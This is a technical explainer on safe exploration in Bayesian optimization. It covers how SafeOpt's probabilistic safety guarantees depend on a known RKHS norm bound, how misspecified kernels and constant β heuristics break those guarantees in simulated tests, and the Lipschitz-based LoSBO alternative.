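# Safe exploration when the model is wrong: misspecification, overconfident uncertainty and unknown unknowns

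## What a safe-exploration guarantee promises

Safe exploration means learning by trying new actions while satisfying a safety constraint throughout the learning process. It is needed when a system must learn on a real patient, machine or building, where a bad trial does real damage. Most learning algorithms sample widely and accept poor early results in order to do better later. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) described settings where this is unacceptable and gave the problem a mathematical form that much later work has kept. One example is therapy after spinal cord injury, in which implanted electrodes stimulate the spinal cord and the clinician looks for the stimulation pattern that produces the most muscle activity. A bad pattern is often painful and harms the patient's rehabilitation.

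Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, tuned the controller of a hot-water radiator in a Siemens simulator, which combined a model of a 25 m² room with real measurements from Zug, Switzerland, over the winter of 2016–17. Two numbers, the controller's gains, determine how strongly the valve reacts when the room is too cold. With low gains the room warms up too slowly, and with high gains the temperature overshoots its target. The algorithm picked one pair of gains each morning and received the results in the evening. The overshoot, the warm-up time and the movement of the valve each had to stay under a limit every day. The algorithm started with a small region around the gains that Siemens already used and widened its range as results came in. Over the heating season, it cut the median cost by 32%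 compared with the fixed controller.

The set of possible actions is D, and f(x) is the safety value of action x. An action is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where the user sets the threshold h. The agent does not know f, but it starts with a seed set S₀ of actions already known to be safe. At each step t, it picks an action x_t and receives a reading y_t, which is f(x_t) plus noise. For the heater, f(x) can be the margin between the overshoot and its limit, with h = 0.

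### The condition in front of the promise

Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without any assumption about f. If f can be anything, a good result at one setting carries no information about the setting next to it. Every method therefore starts from a model class, the set of environments or functions that it can represent and treats as possible. Someone trying to open a bicycle lock by working through the codes 000 to 999 has a model class with a thousand members. If the lock has four digits, that class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the truth. A class that does contain the truth is well-specified, or realizable. *DEUP* (2021) formally defines misspecification in the same way, as the case where the best possible predictor f* is not in the learner's hypothesis space H. The term also covers other broken assumptions, such as a wrong description of the noise.

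In safe exploration, the model class usually contains functions that are smooth to some stated degree, so that similar actions have similar results. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the agent takes is safe, provided that the true environment lies in the model class, the noise behaves as assumed, and the starting actions are safe. The user chooses δ, often about 0.01.

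Sui and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for their algorithm SafeOpt. It holds if f changes no faster than a known rate, the complexity of f stays below a known number, the noise averages zero and has a limited size, and the seed set is safe. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) proved a counterpart for reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the world and an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. They too assume a particular kind of noise, known limits on rates of change, a known bound on complexity and a cautious starting policy that is already safe. Their guarantee also holds with probability 1 − δ, for every episode of learning. But they define safety somewhat differently. They cap the expected total of future costs, which is an average over runs, whereas Sui and colleagues require every action to clear the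 threshold.

### How the proof works

The argument behind these theorems is short, and a simple example illustrates it. Suppose a heater has a dial with settings from 0 to 10, and its overshoot must never exceed 2.0 °C. An engineer knows setting 3 is safe. She assumes that the overshoot changes by at most 0.5 °C from one setting to the next, and that the thermometer is off by at most 0.1 °C.

On the first day, the agent uses setting 3 and measures an overshoot of 0.8 °C. The true overshoot is at most 0.9 °C. In the worst case, setting 4 gives 1.4 °C, setting 5 gives 1.9 °C and setting 6 gives 2.4 °C, so settings 4 and 5 join the safe set and setting 6 does not. On the second day, the agent tries setting 5 and measures 1.2 °C. The true overshoot is at most 1.3 °C, so the worst case for setting 6 drops to 1.8 °C and setting 6 joins the safe set too.

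Every action in this process can be proved safe by induction, as long as the bounds are valid. The first action is safe because the engineer vouched for it. Each later action comes from a set whose worst case lies under the limit, and with valid bounds the true value cannot be worse than that. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof in a few lines for a function with a known maximum slope and noise of a known maximum size. Under those two assumptions the result holds with certainty, so it contains no δ.

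The δ is needed when the noise is unbounded. A Gaussian error is usually small but can be any size, so a run of misleading readings will occasionally make a bad setting look good. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) requires safety only with high probability, on the grounds that no method can pick safe actions with certainty when the function is unknown and the readings are noisy. A confidence set replaces the fixed bounds of the toy example. It is a set of models that depends on the data and contains the true model with a stated probability if the assumptions hold. An opinion poll's margin of error works the same way. A pollster who reports 41 to 47 percent is using a procedure that produces a range containing the true share in, say, 95 polls out of 100.

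A confidence set for safe exploration has to meet a harder standard than the pollster's. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write the requirement for a lower bound ℓ_t as

P[ f(x) ≥ ℓ_t(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The bound must hold for all actions and all steps at once, because the agent seeks out actions whose bound has just cleared the threshold, and a single wrongly cleared action can cause an accident. A bound that failed independently with probability 1% at each step would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred steps. When the joint bound holds, the earlier induction still applies. The agent acts only inside an under-approximation of the true safe set, which *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) calls the pessimistic set. The pessimistic set grows as data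 arrive. For a moving system such as a vehicle, the paper also requires that the agent can get back from wherever it goes.

Suppose the valve in the toy heater sticks, then comes loose between settings 5 and 6, making the overshoot jump by 1.2 °C. The true overshoot at setting 5 is 1.2 °C, as the thermometer showed. The agent computes a worst case of 1.8 °C for setting 6, tries it, and gets 2.4 °C. The thermometer stayed within its tolerance and the arithmetic was correct, but the overshoot rose more between the two settings than the engineer had assumed it could.

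### What δ covers

Sui and colleagues state the guarantee for a fixed unknown function f, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that the probability is over the process that generates the data. So δ limits the share of hypothetical reruns, with the same f and fresh noise, in which unlucky readings lead the agent to take an unsafe action. It does not cover the chance that the model class is wrong.

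Fiedler and colleagues ran such repetitions in simulation. They generated an artificial function, ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times from random safe starting points with new noise each time, and set δ to 0.01, which allows for about 100 unsafe runs. When they used a valid bound and the true value of the function's complexity (its RKHS norm), no runs were unsafe. They then set the assumed norm to 2.5, far below the true value, so that the function fell outside the assumed class. With δ still at 0.01, 1,338 runs (over 13%) were unsafe.

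The two kinds of failure also differ in how they spread. If a firm installs a method with δ = 0.01 in 1,000 similar rooms and the assumptions hold, it should expect unsafe actions in at most ten of them. But if the firm's valves have a jump that the model class excludes, every room with that valve can fail in the same way. Choosing a smaller δ helps little. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that her model class is wrong, the chance of an unsafe action is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 6%. Cutting δ to 0.0001 lowers this bound to about 5%, and no smaller δ can bring it below 5%. The 5% is also her own guess, since the theorem does not provide it.

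When the class is wrong, the theorem no longer guarantees safety, but an accident is not certain. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), the agent can still be safe when the true dynamics lie outside the model's uncertainty set, as long as the worst case inside the set is at least as bad for safety as what really happens. For example, a heater model that is wrong about the valve but always overestimates the overshoot will keep the room within its limit. However, checking this condition requires a comparison with the true dynamics, which the agent does not know.

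### Uncertainty inside the class

Many methods also assign a probability to each model in the class. A Bayesian method starts with a set of these probabilities, called the prior, and updates it on the data to get the posterior. Suppose somebody has lost her keys and thinks there is a 60% chance they are in her coat, 30% in the kitchen and 10% in the car. She searches the coat thoroughly and finds nothing, so her posterior is 75% for the kitchen and 25% for the car. If she actually left the keys at a neighbour's house, these probabilities still add up to 100%, and she can't tell from them that she left out the right place.

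Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, as with a coin toss, where no further information will settle the result in advance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A person may be just as unsure whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail, but a dictionary settles it. In safe exploration, epistemic uncertainty normally has a narrower sense, uncertainty about which model in the class is right, and more data can reduce it.

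Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "epistemic uncertainty" more broadly, to include "model uncertainty", which is doubt about whether the model class is the right one. They observe that learning methods generally ignore model uncertainty because it is hard to quantify. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021) warns that leaving it out of epistemic uncertainty can give the false impression that the model has captured the truth. Kato (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, treats it as an open question whether estimates of either kind of uncertainty are reliable under misspecification.

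A narrower class also tends to produce more confident predictions, which can be misleading. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that separates positive from negative points by drawing a rectangle. If only upright rectangles are allowed, all those that fit the data classify a particular new point the same way. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, the same data leave that point undecided, so the earlier certainty came from the restriction on shapes.

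Calibration usually means that stated confidence matches observed frequency. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain. Calibration depends on which days are counted, so a forecaster who is calibrated over the whole year may be badly off in the thunderstorm season. The safe-exploration literature uses the word for a stronger condition. Wendl and colleagues call a model well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie inside the plausible set everywhere and in every episode. A model can be well calibrated on average over past data without meeting this condition.

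### Three faults that look alike

An unsafe action that the method had cleared as safe can have at least three causes, and they call for different remedies.

The class of possibilities that the model considers may be wrong, and more data of the same kind does not add a missing one. Fiducioso and colleagues give the example of a heating algorithm that ignores outdoor temperature and does all its learning on days at +5 °C. When the weather turns to −5 °C, its model contains no uncertainty about the change, so it may choose unsafe gains. They therefore made outdoor temperature an input. They treated other influences, such as sunshine, people in the room and open windows, as random noise with mean zero. That assumption can also fail, since a sunny afternoon pushes the temperature the same way for hours. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023)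 shows a subtler case, in which SafeOpt broke the safety requirement because its model used the wrong kernel (the function that fixes how similar two actions are), even though it had a bound computed correctly for the true kernel.

A wrong prior within a right class is a milder fault, because data can correct it. Suppose the class contains a slow radiator and a fast one, and the prior favours the slow one by 999 to 1. The radiator is actually fast, and each day's readings are ten times likelier if it is fast than if it is slow. After three days the odds are about even, and after five they are roughly 100 to 1 for the fast radiator. If the prior had given the fast radiator a probability of exactly zero, no amount of data would have moved the odds, and the fault would have been a wrong class. Even with a correctable prior, the agent acts on the wrong belief for the first three days, which is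 a safety risk. How far δ covers this risk depends on the version of the guarantee. SafeOpt's theorem holds for each function in the class separately. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) uses the Bayesian version, in which the unknown functions are random draws from the prior. A probability averaged over such draws can be correct overall and still far too optimistic for a function that is very unusual under the prior.

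The remaining fault is a bad approximation, where the class and the prior are both fine but the computer works with something other than what they imply. Exact posteriors often take too much computation, and valid bounds are often so wide that the agent can hardly explore. SafeOpt-type methods set their bounds at the model's estimate plus or minus β standard deviations, and practitioners commonly replace the β that the proof requires with a constant. Fiducioso and colleagues fixed β at 2 because it performed best in their simulations, although their introduction describes the method as provably safe. The posterior is still exact in such a case and the shortcut is in the bounds, but the effect on the guarantee is the same. Fiedler and colleagues also tested β = 2, using the right kernel and the same function as in their other runs. Of 10,000 runs, 2,862 were unsafe, more than twice as many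 as with the misstated norm. Both counts come from a single artificial function, so the ranking may not hold for other problems.

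## Confidence sets and the bound that must be known in advance

SafeOpt uses Gaussian-process regression to predict f, with confidence intervals, at actions the agent has not tried yet. How wide the intervals must be depends on a bound on the norm of f, which the user must supply before the first trial. The intervals are too narrow if the user understates the norm or fixes the scaling factor β at 2.

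### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Under such a distribution, the values of f at any finite list of actions follow a joint normal distribution. Users normally set its mean to zero before any data arrive, and a function called the kernel fixes how strongly the values at two actions vary together. If the kernel value k(x, x′) is near 1, f should be almost the same at x and x′. If it is near 0, a reading at x carries almost no information about x′. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel,

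k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2s²),

where d is the distance between the two actions and s is the length scale, which the user chooses. Two actions half a length scale apart have a kernel value of 0.88. At three length scales the value has dropped to 0.01.

After t measurements, the regression gives every action x a prediction μ_t(x), the posterior mean, and a standard deviation σ_t(x), which the rest of this section calls the spread:

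μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t(x)² = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y is the list of readings, K_t is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured actions, k_t(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured action, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance the user assumes. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings. The spread is small near measured actions and returns to its starting value far from them.

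The readings y appear in the formula for the prediction but not in the one for the spread, which depends on the kernel and on where the agent has measured. With a fixed kernel, the spread is therefore no larger for a function that is rougher than the user assumed, even if the readings varied widely. Many users re-estimate the length scale from the readings as they go, so the readings affect the spread indirectly, but Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for this practice are emerging only slowly.

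### One round of SafeOpt

The algorithm of Sui and colleagues repeats the same steps in every round:

1. The agent computes an interval for each action, which reaches β spreads to either side of the prediction, and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that action. The ends of the resulting interval are the lower limit ℓ_t(x) and the upper limit u_t(x).
2. It updates the safe set. An action x′ joins if some action x that was already safe satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where L is the known maximum slope of f.
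3. It looks for expanders, the safe actions that might let in new ones. An action x is an expander if u_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set.
4. It looks for possible maximizers, the safe actions whose upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit in the safe set.
5. Among the expanders and possible maximizers, it tries the action with the widest interval and adds the reading to the data.

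In the heater dial example, f is the safety margin, h = 0, and L is 0.5 °C per setting. We consider only the settings from 3 upward. Suppose the interval at setting 3, which is known to be safe, runs from 0.9 to 1.3. Setting 4 joins the safe set because 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and setting 5 stays out because 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. If the interval at setting 4 runs from 0.2 to 1.6, both settings are expanders, because a margin at the top of either interval would be high enough to add setting 5 to the safe set. The agent tries setting 4 next because its interval is wider.

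Sui and colleagues also prove that, after enough rounds, the agent finds an action nearly as good as the best it can safely reach. Safety and this result hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and both depend on valid intervals. Intersecting valid intervals only makes them tighter, but if one is wrong, the intersection makes the error permanent, because a lower limit can rise from round to round but never fall. A later reading that contradicts the limit does not remove any action from the safe set.

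Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that certifies an action when the action's own lower limit reaches h, and they say that users can then drop the slope limit L in practice. According to Fiedler and colleagues, a version without L has been particularly popular in robotics. Its safety depends entirely on the prediction, the spread and β.

### Where the norm enters

Each kernel has its own family of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The simplest members are weighted sums of copies of the kernel, f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ), and the other members are limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a simple member is the square root of

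‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A function has a large norm if it takes large values or changes quickly over short distances. Two actions with a kernel value of 0.9 are a little under half a length scale apart. A function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, but a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.47, even though its magnitude at each action is the same.

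SafeOpt's proof requires an upper bound on this norm, and the bound goes straight into the width of the intervals. In the original paper the half-width is √β_t times the spread, with

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ).

B is an upper bound on the squared norm. γ_t is the most information that t readings could provide about f under the chosen kernel, and it grows with the number of readings and the flexibility of the kernel. The constants in this formula are very large. With B = 100, ten readings, δ = 0.01 and γ_t as low as 1, the interval extends 315 spreads to either side of the prediction, so hardly any new action could qualify as safe.

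Fiedler and colleagues use a much tighter bound, which they draw from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013. For an assumed norm bound B (now on the norm itself, not its square) the half-width is β_t times the spread, with

β_t = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ),

where R limits the size of the noise. The second term covers the noise, and the agent can compute it from R, δ and the places where it has measured. The first term is simply the user's assumption about f. Choosing a smaller δ changes the second term and leaves the first alone. The formula also implies that β can never be smaller than B. A user who fixes β at 2 therefore has this formula's backing only for functions with a norm below 2.

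### One reading that fits two norm bounds

The role of B is easiest to see without noise. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the error bound for this case:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) · √(B² − ‖μ‖²).

Here ‖μ‖ is the norm of the prediction itself, which is the lowest norm that any function passing through the data can have.

An action is safe if f is at least 0. Suppose the agent has taken one reading, f(x₁) = 2, and is considering a new action x with k(x₁, x) = 0.9. The prediction at x is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the spread is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.436. The predicted function is 2k(·, x₁), which has norm 2, so the error is at most 0.436 × √(B² − 4).

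If the user assumes B = 2.5, the error is at most 0.65, so the lower limit is 1.15 and the agent certifies x as safe. If the user assumes B = 10, the error can be as large as 4.27, so the lower limit is −2.47 and the agent must avoid x. The decision changes at about B = 4.6.

The single reading fits both assumptions equally well. One function with norm 10 passes through the value 2 at x₁ and has the value −2.47 at x. Many functions with norms under 2.5 also pass through that point, and none of them falls below 1.15 at x. The reading rules out norms below 2 but gives no information about how far above 2 the true norm is. If the user has assumed 2.5 and the true function is the one with norm 10, the agent discovers the error when it tries x.

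### Tests with functions of known norm

Nobody knows the norm of a real heater's response, so Fiedler and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial functions, whose norm they could set. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with norm 10, using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14.

Their first experiment tested only the intervals, not safety. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings at random points. They ran the regression on each data set with the correct kernel and length scale, then checked whether the whole function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction. Averaged across functions, it went outside that range in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

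The standard deviation around that average was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 that would result if every function either always failed or never failed. So for most of the functions, the interval of two spreads must have held nearly every time or failed nearly every time. Whether it holds seems to depend mostly on the user's function and much less on the noise.

The average calls for some caution because the preprint and the journal version describe the test differently. According to the preprint, Fiedler and colleagues took readings between 0 and 1 but checked the function from −2 to 2. Their journal version places the functions on the range from 0 to 1. If the check did cover the wider range, much of it was far from any data, where an interval of two spreads is least likely to contain a function with norm 10.

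The second experiment ran SafeOpt itself. Fiedler and colleagues set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that a sizeable part of the range was unsafe. They gave the algorithm the function's true maximum slope plus 10%, and in the main comparison let it take 20 readings per run. The counts of unsafe runs in the previous section match the results for the worst of the 100 functions. The figures for all of them look like this:

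| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (the true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the value of the action the algorithm recommends at the end, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the best possible value is 100%.

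When the norm was understated by a factor of four, as 2.5, the rate of unsafe runs on the worst function was more than 13 times the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows. The average rate across functions was 0.859%, which is below that limit. But SafeOpt's guarantee applies to each function separately, so a low average doesn't show that the misstated norm was harmless. An engineer has one machine to tune and doesn't know where its function falls in this range.

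The results also explain the ranking of the two shortcuts. With B = 2.5, β starts at 2.5 and the noise term raises it further, so the intervals are always wider than with β = 2. Both shortcuts give intervals that are far too narrow for a function with norm 10, for which the valid β is above 10.

With the true norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although δ would have allowed 10,000 unsafe runs. The valid intervals are therefore much wider than necessary for these functions. In nearly a third of the runs, the algorithm never got started.

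These tests show that a constant β does not preserve the guarantee, since a β of 2 led to unsafe actions even though the kernel and the slope limit were correct and the functions had only one input. But the percentages do not apply to real machines, because they depend on the chosen norm, the threshold and how the random functions were built. Fiedler and colleagues observe that their main method of building functions produces bumpier ones than an alternative method, and that bumpier functions seem harder for the intervals to contain. A real controller's response could be smoother or rougher than these functions, and it usually depends on several inputs.

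### Why the norm is hard to know

A maximum slope has units an engineer can interpret, such as degrees of overshoot per dial setting, and she might get it from a data sheet, physics or a detailed simulation. The RKHS norm has no everyday meaning like this. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it. For many kernels, it can be written as a weighted integral over all the frequencies in f, which works like an energy that penalizes rapid oscillation. It can also be written as an infinite sum or as the solution of various optimization problems. These descriptions are useful for understanding the norm and proving theorems, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which someone has used them to turn practical knowledge about a system into an upper bound on the norm.

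Measurements alone do not give an upper bound on the norm of f either. As Wenzel and colleagues explain, a finite set of exact readings gives only a lower bound, because the smoothest function through the data never has a larger norm than f. More readings can raise this lower bound, but f might still have a narrow dip between two of them, which can add a great deal to the norm. With noisy readings, even the lower bound becomes uncertain.

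In safe exploration, the agent needs B to decide which actions it may try, so it can't first estimate B by trying actions across the whole range. Later work replaces the norm with limits on slope and noise, or estimates the norm from samples under extra assumptions.

This difficulty arises only in methods that use B as an input. Fiedler and colleagues point out that much of the theory of kernel methods only requires the norm to be finite, so a statistician can prove that an estimate converges at a certain rate without knowing the norm's value. SafeOpt, however, needs a number for B in its formula for β before the first trial.

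### Why a very large bound does not solve the problem

An obvious way out would be to assume an enormous B. This is safe as long as B really is above the true norm, but it shortens the distance over which a reading can certify anything. In the noise-free example, with f(x₁) = 2 and a threshold of 0, the agent can certify a new action only if

k(x₁, x) ≥ √(1 − 4/B²).

With the squared exponential kernel and B = 2.5, the algorithm can certify actions up to 1.0 length scales away. This distance falls to 0.20 length scales with B = 10 and 0.10 with B = 20. For large B, doubling the bound halves the distance.

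SafeOpt works on a finite list of actions, so a user with a continuous dial has to divide it into steps. Once the certified distance is shorter than one step, the agent can't certify any new actions. Repeating actions already known to be safe adds no information when measurements are noise-free. When they are noisy, repetition reduces the uncertainty due to noise, but the limit set by B remains.

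The slope condition in the original SafeOpt does not avoid this problem, because the algorithm subtracts the slope term from a lower limit that already depends on B. In Fiedler and colleagues' tests, raising the bound from the true norm of 10 to 20 increased the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. A twofold overestimate is modest for a quantity that nobody knows how to estimate. Fiedler and colleagues add that users have no way to judge what a "very conservative" value would be. A B of 1,000 may be far too cautious for one system and too low for another.

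### When the kernel itself is wrong

So far we have assumed that the kernel is correct and only B is in doubt. But a value of B is meaningful only for a particular kernel, which the user also has to choose. The kernel's length scale matters most. If it is too long, the regression treats distant actions as more closely related than they are.

Suppose the user of the noise-free example assumes a length scale four times the true one. The kernel value between x₁ and x rises from 0.9 to 0.993, and the spread at x falls from 0.436 to 0.114. With B = 10 the lower limit is now 0.87, so the agent certifies an action that the same B ruled out under the correct length scale. The bound still looks cautious, but it allows a much smaller class of functions, because a norm of 10 permits far less variation under the longer length scale. For example, a function that equals 1 at x₁ and −1 at x needs a norm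 of at least 4.47 under the correct kernel and at least 17.5 under the stretched one.

The true function can also lie outside the RKHS, and then no finite B is large enough. Suppose the kernels are squared exponential on a continuous range, and f is a single bump with the shape of the true kernel. The Fourier form of the norm shows that f has a finite norm under the assumed kernel only if the assumed length scale is less than √2, or about 1.41, times the true one. This problem cannot arise on a finite list of actions because, as Sui and colleagues note, every function on a finite set belongs to the RKHS of a sufficiently flexible kernel. But the norm can still exceed any B a user would think of choosing.

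SafeOpt's proof needs f itself to be in the kernel's RKHS, with a norm below B. Fiedler and colleagues explain why the squared exponential kernel does not guarantee this, though it is sometimes defended as very flexible. They accept that functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. But a close approximation does not put f in the RKHS, and the approximating functions may have larger and larger norms as they get closer to f.

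Fiedler and colleagues also tested a length scale four times too long, using Matérn kernels, a family that allows rougher functions. Their preprint reports unsafe actions in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the average over all functions cannot exceed the rate on the worst one, but either is well above the 1% that δ allowed. A length scale five times too short mainly hurt performance. Using the wrong kernel family with the right length scale hardly changed the results, and they suspect that the length scale matters more than the family, though they base this on only one pair of kernels.

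### Constants that have worked on real machines

Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that set β to a constant 2, 3 or 4. They infer that even the original SafeOpt experiments used some heuristic, though the 2015 paper does not report the setting.

Defenders of the constants can point out that people have used methods of this type to tune robots and controllers and reported success, as Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge. If a β of 2 were as dangerous as it appears in the artificial tests, one might expect to have heard of more accidents.

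The strength of the evidence from these successes depends partly on their number. In the artificial tests, a β of 2 led to unsafe actions in 3.95% of runs on average. At that rate, ten runs on ten different functions would all be safe about two times out of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe runs is below 1%, an engineer would need about 300 consecutive safe runs. Runs on real machines are slow and expensive, so few projects could collect that many.

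How a user chooses the constant also matters. Someone who tries several values and keeps the one that caused no trouble has risked unsafe actions during tuning. Fiedler and colleagues argue that this amounts to a different algorithm, since the original problem allows no unsafe action at any point. They describe picking 2 because it worked for other people as cautious optimization. That may be sensible when a failure means picking up a drone and starting again, but it is much less sensible when the machine is attached to a patient.

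Still, the defence is partly right. In the interval tests, a β of 2 held almost every time for many of the functions, even though their norm was five times higher. A long record of safe runs on one machine is therefore good evidence that the constant suits that machine. It is weaker evidence about the next machine, because the same constant failed nearly every time for other functions in the same tests. The engineer's confidence comes from experience with a particular kind of system, not from the theorem's δ, so it would be misleading to quote a 99% guarantee.

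### Practice in 2025 and 2026

There is still a gap between the theorem and its use. In 2025 Fiedler and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, all previous implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms had replaced the valid bounds with heuristics, usually a constant such as 2. They concluded that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm. In May 2026 Wenzel and colleagues still described heuristics that invalidate the guarantees as normal practice. The two papers are not independent surveys of the field, because Fiedler is an author of both and the 2025 paper summarizes the 2024 study.

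It is still common to model the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process and to stay in regions that are safe with high probability, according to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers have also made the noise part of the intervals tighter and more general. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) split the error into B times a version of the spread, plus a separate term for the noise. This lets them handle correlated noise and noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and in most of their tests it gives narrower intervals than the bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. As in the earlier results, they assume that the user knows the correct kernel and a valid B, and they name a wrong kernel and a wrong B as limitations of all methods of this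 kind.

One of their own tests seems to show how easily B can be set too low. They take a control benchmark from earlier work, with the unknown function exp(−x²)·sin(10x) and the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/0.005), and set B = 1. The function is about 0.976 at x = 0.157 and about −0.976 at x = −0.157. The kernel value between these points is practically zero, so by the formula for the norm any function with these two values has a norm of at least 1.38. On the published figures, then, the assumed bound is too low and the true function lies outside the class that the guarantee covers. All the methods compared used the same B, so their ranking may well still hold. The bound could be checked by hand here because the function was given by a formula, but such a check is never possible on a real machine.

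## Replacing the assumption with a weaker or measured one

SafeOpt's proof needs a bound B on the norm of f, and nobody knows how to obtain one for a real machine. Some researchers have therefore based the safety proof on other quantities or tried to estimate B from data. Others have accepted a weaker guarantee.

### Safety from slope and noise alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. (A Lipschitz constant is a maximum slope.) It is SafeOpt with a different rule for admitting actions to the safe set. After a reading y_t at action x_t, a new action x joins if

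y_t − E − L·d(x_t, x) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible noise and L is the maximum slope of f. The engineer in the heater example used the same calculation to admit settings 4 and 5.

The proof is short. The noise is at most E, so the true value at x_t is at least y_t − E. The slope is at most L, so the value at x is lower than the value at x_t by at most L·d(x_t, x). Together these give

f(x) ≥ y_t − E − L·d(x_t, x) ≥ h.

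The induction from the heater example then covers the whole run.

This argument does not use a kernel, norm or β. LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process to the readings, but only uses it to choose among actions that have already passed the slope test. A bad model can lead to wasted trials on uninformative actions, but it cannot add unsafe actions to that set. The user can therefore fix β at 2, change it halfway through, or re-estimate the length scale after every reading without affecting safety.

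On the artificial functions from the SafeOpt tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, even with β at 2. Only 0.018% of its runs never started, compared with 30.40% for SafeOpt with the true norm, and its final performance was 90.90%, compared with 82.45%. But Fiedler and colleagues gave both algorithms a value of L computed from the true function. An engineer with a new machine has to find L some other way and, as with B, can't do so by trying actions across the whole range.

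LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding nearly the best action it can safely reach, because the proof relies on deriving the safe set from the model, which LoSBO does not do. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some unusual functions properly, although they found none in their tests.

LoSBO can become unsafe if L or E is too low. The proof also shows that if the true limits are L′ and E′, an admitted action can fall below the threshold by at most (E′ − E) + (L′ − L)·d, where d is its distance from the reading used to admit it. If E is correct but the true slope is 0.6 °C per setting and the engineer assumed 0.5, an action two settings away can exceed the overshoot limit by at most 0.2 °C. Such errors do not build up from round to round, because each admission starts from an actual reading. But some systems have no valid limits, because on a continuous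 dial no finite L covers a sudden jump like the one from the sticking valve, and no finite E covers Gaussian noise.

An action exactly at the threshold is safe, but an unlucky reading can make it look unsafe and trigger a disruptive emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E to avoid these false alarms, as they did in their tests, although this slows exploration.

### Why the data give only a lower bound on the norm

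Other researchers keep the norm in the proof and try to estimate it. The difficulty is easiest to see when the readings are exact. Let s be the interpolant, the lowest-norm function that passes through every reading. It is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, one for each measured action.

Functions in an RKHS have an inner product, as vectors do, and the inner product of a function g with the kernel copy at x_i is simply g(x_i). The remainder f − s is zero at every measured action, so its inner product with each of those copies is zero. It is therefore at right angles to s, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

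‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

The agent can compute the first term on the right. The second comes from the remainder, a function that is zero at every point the agent has measured, so the readings don't determine its size. In the earlier example with the single reading f(x₁) = 2, the interpolant has norm 2. If the norm of f is 10, the remainder has a norm of about 9.8.

### Simulated functions as a guide to the norm

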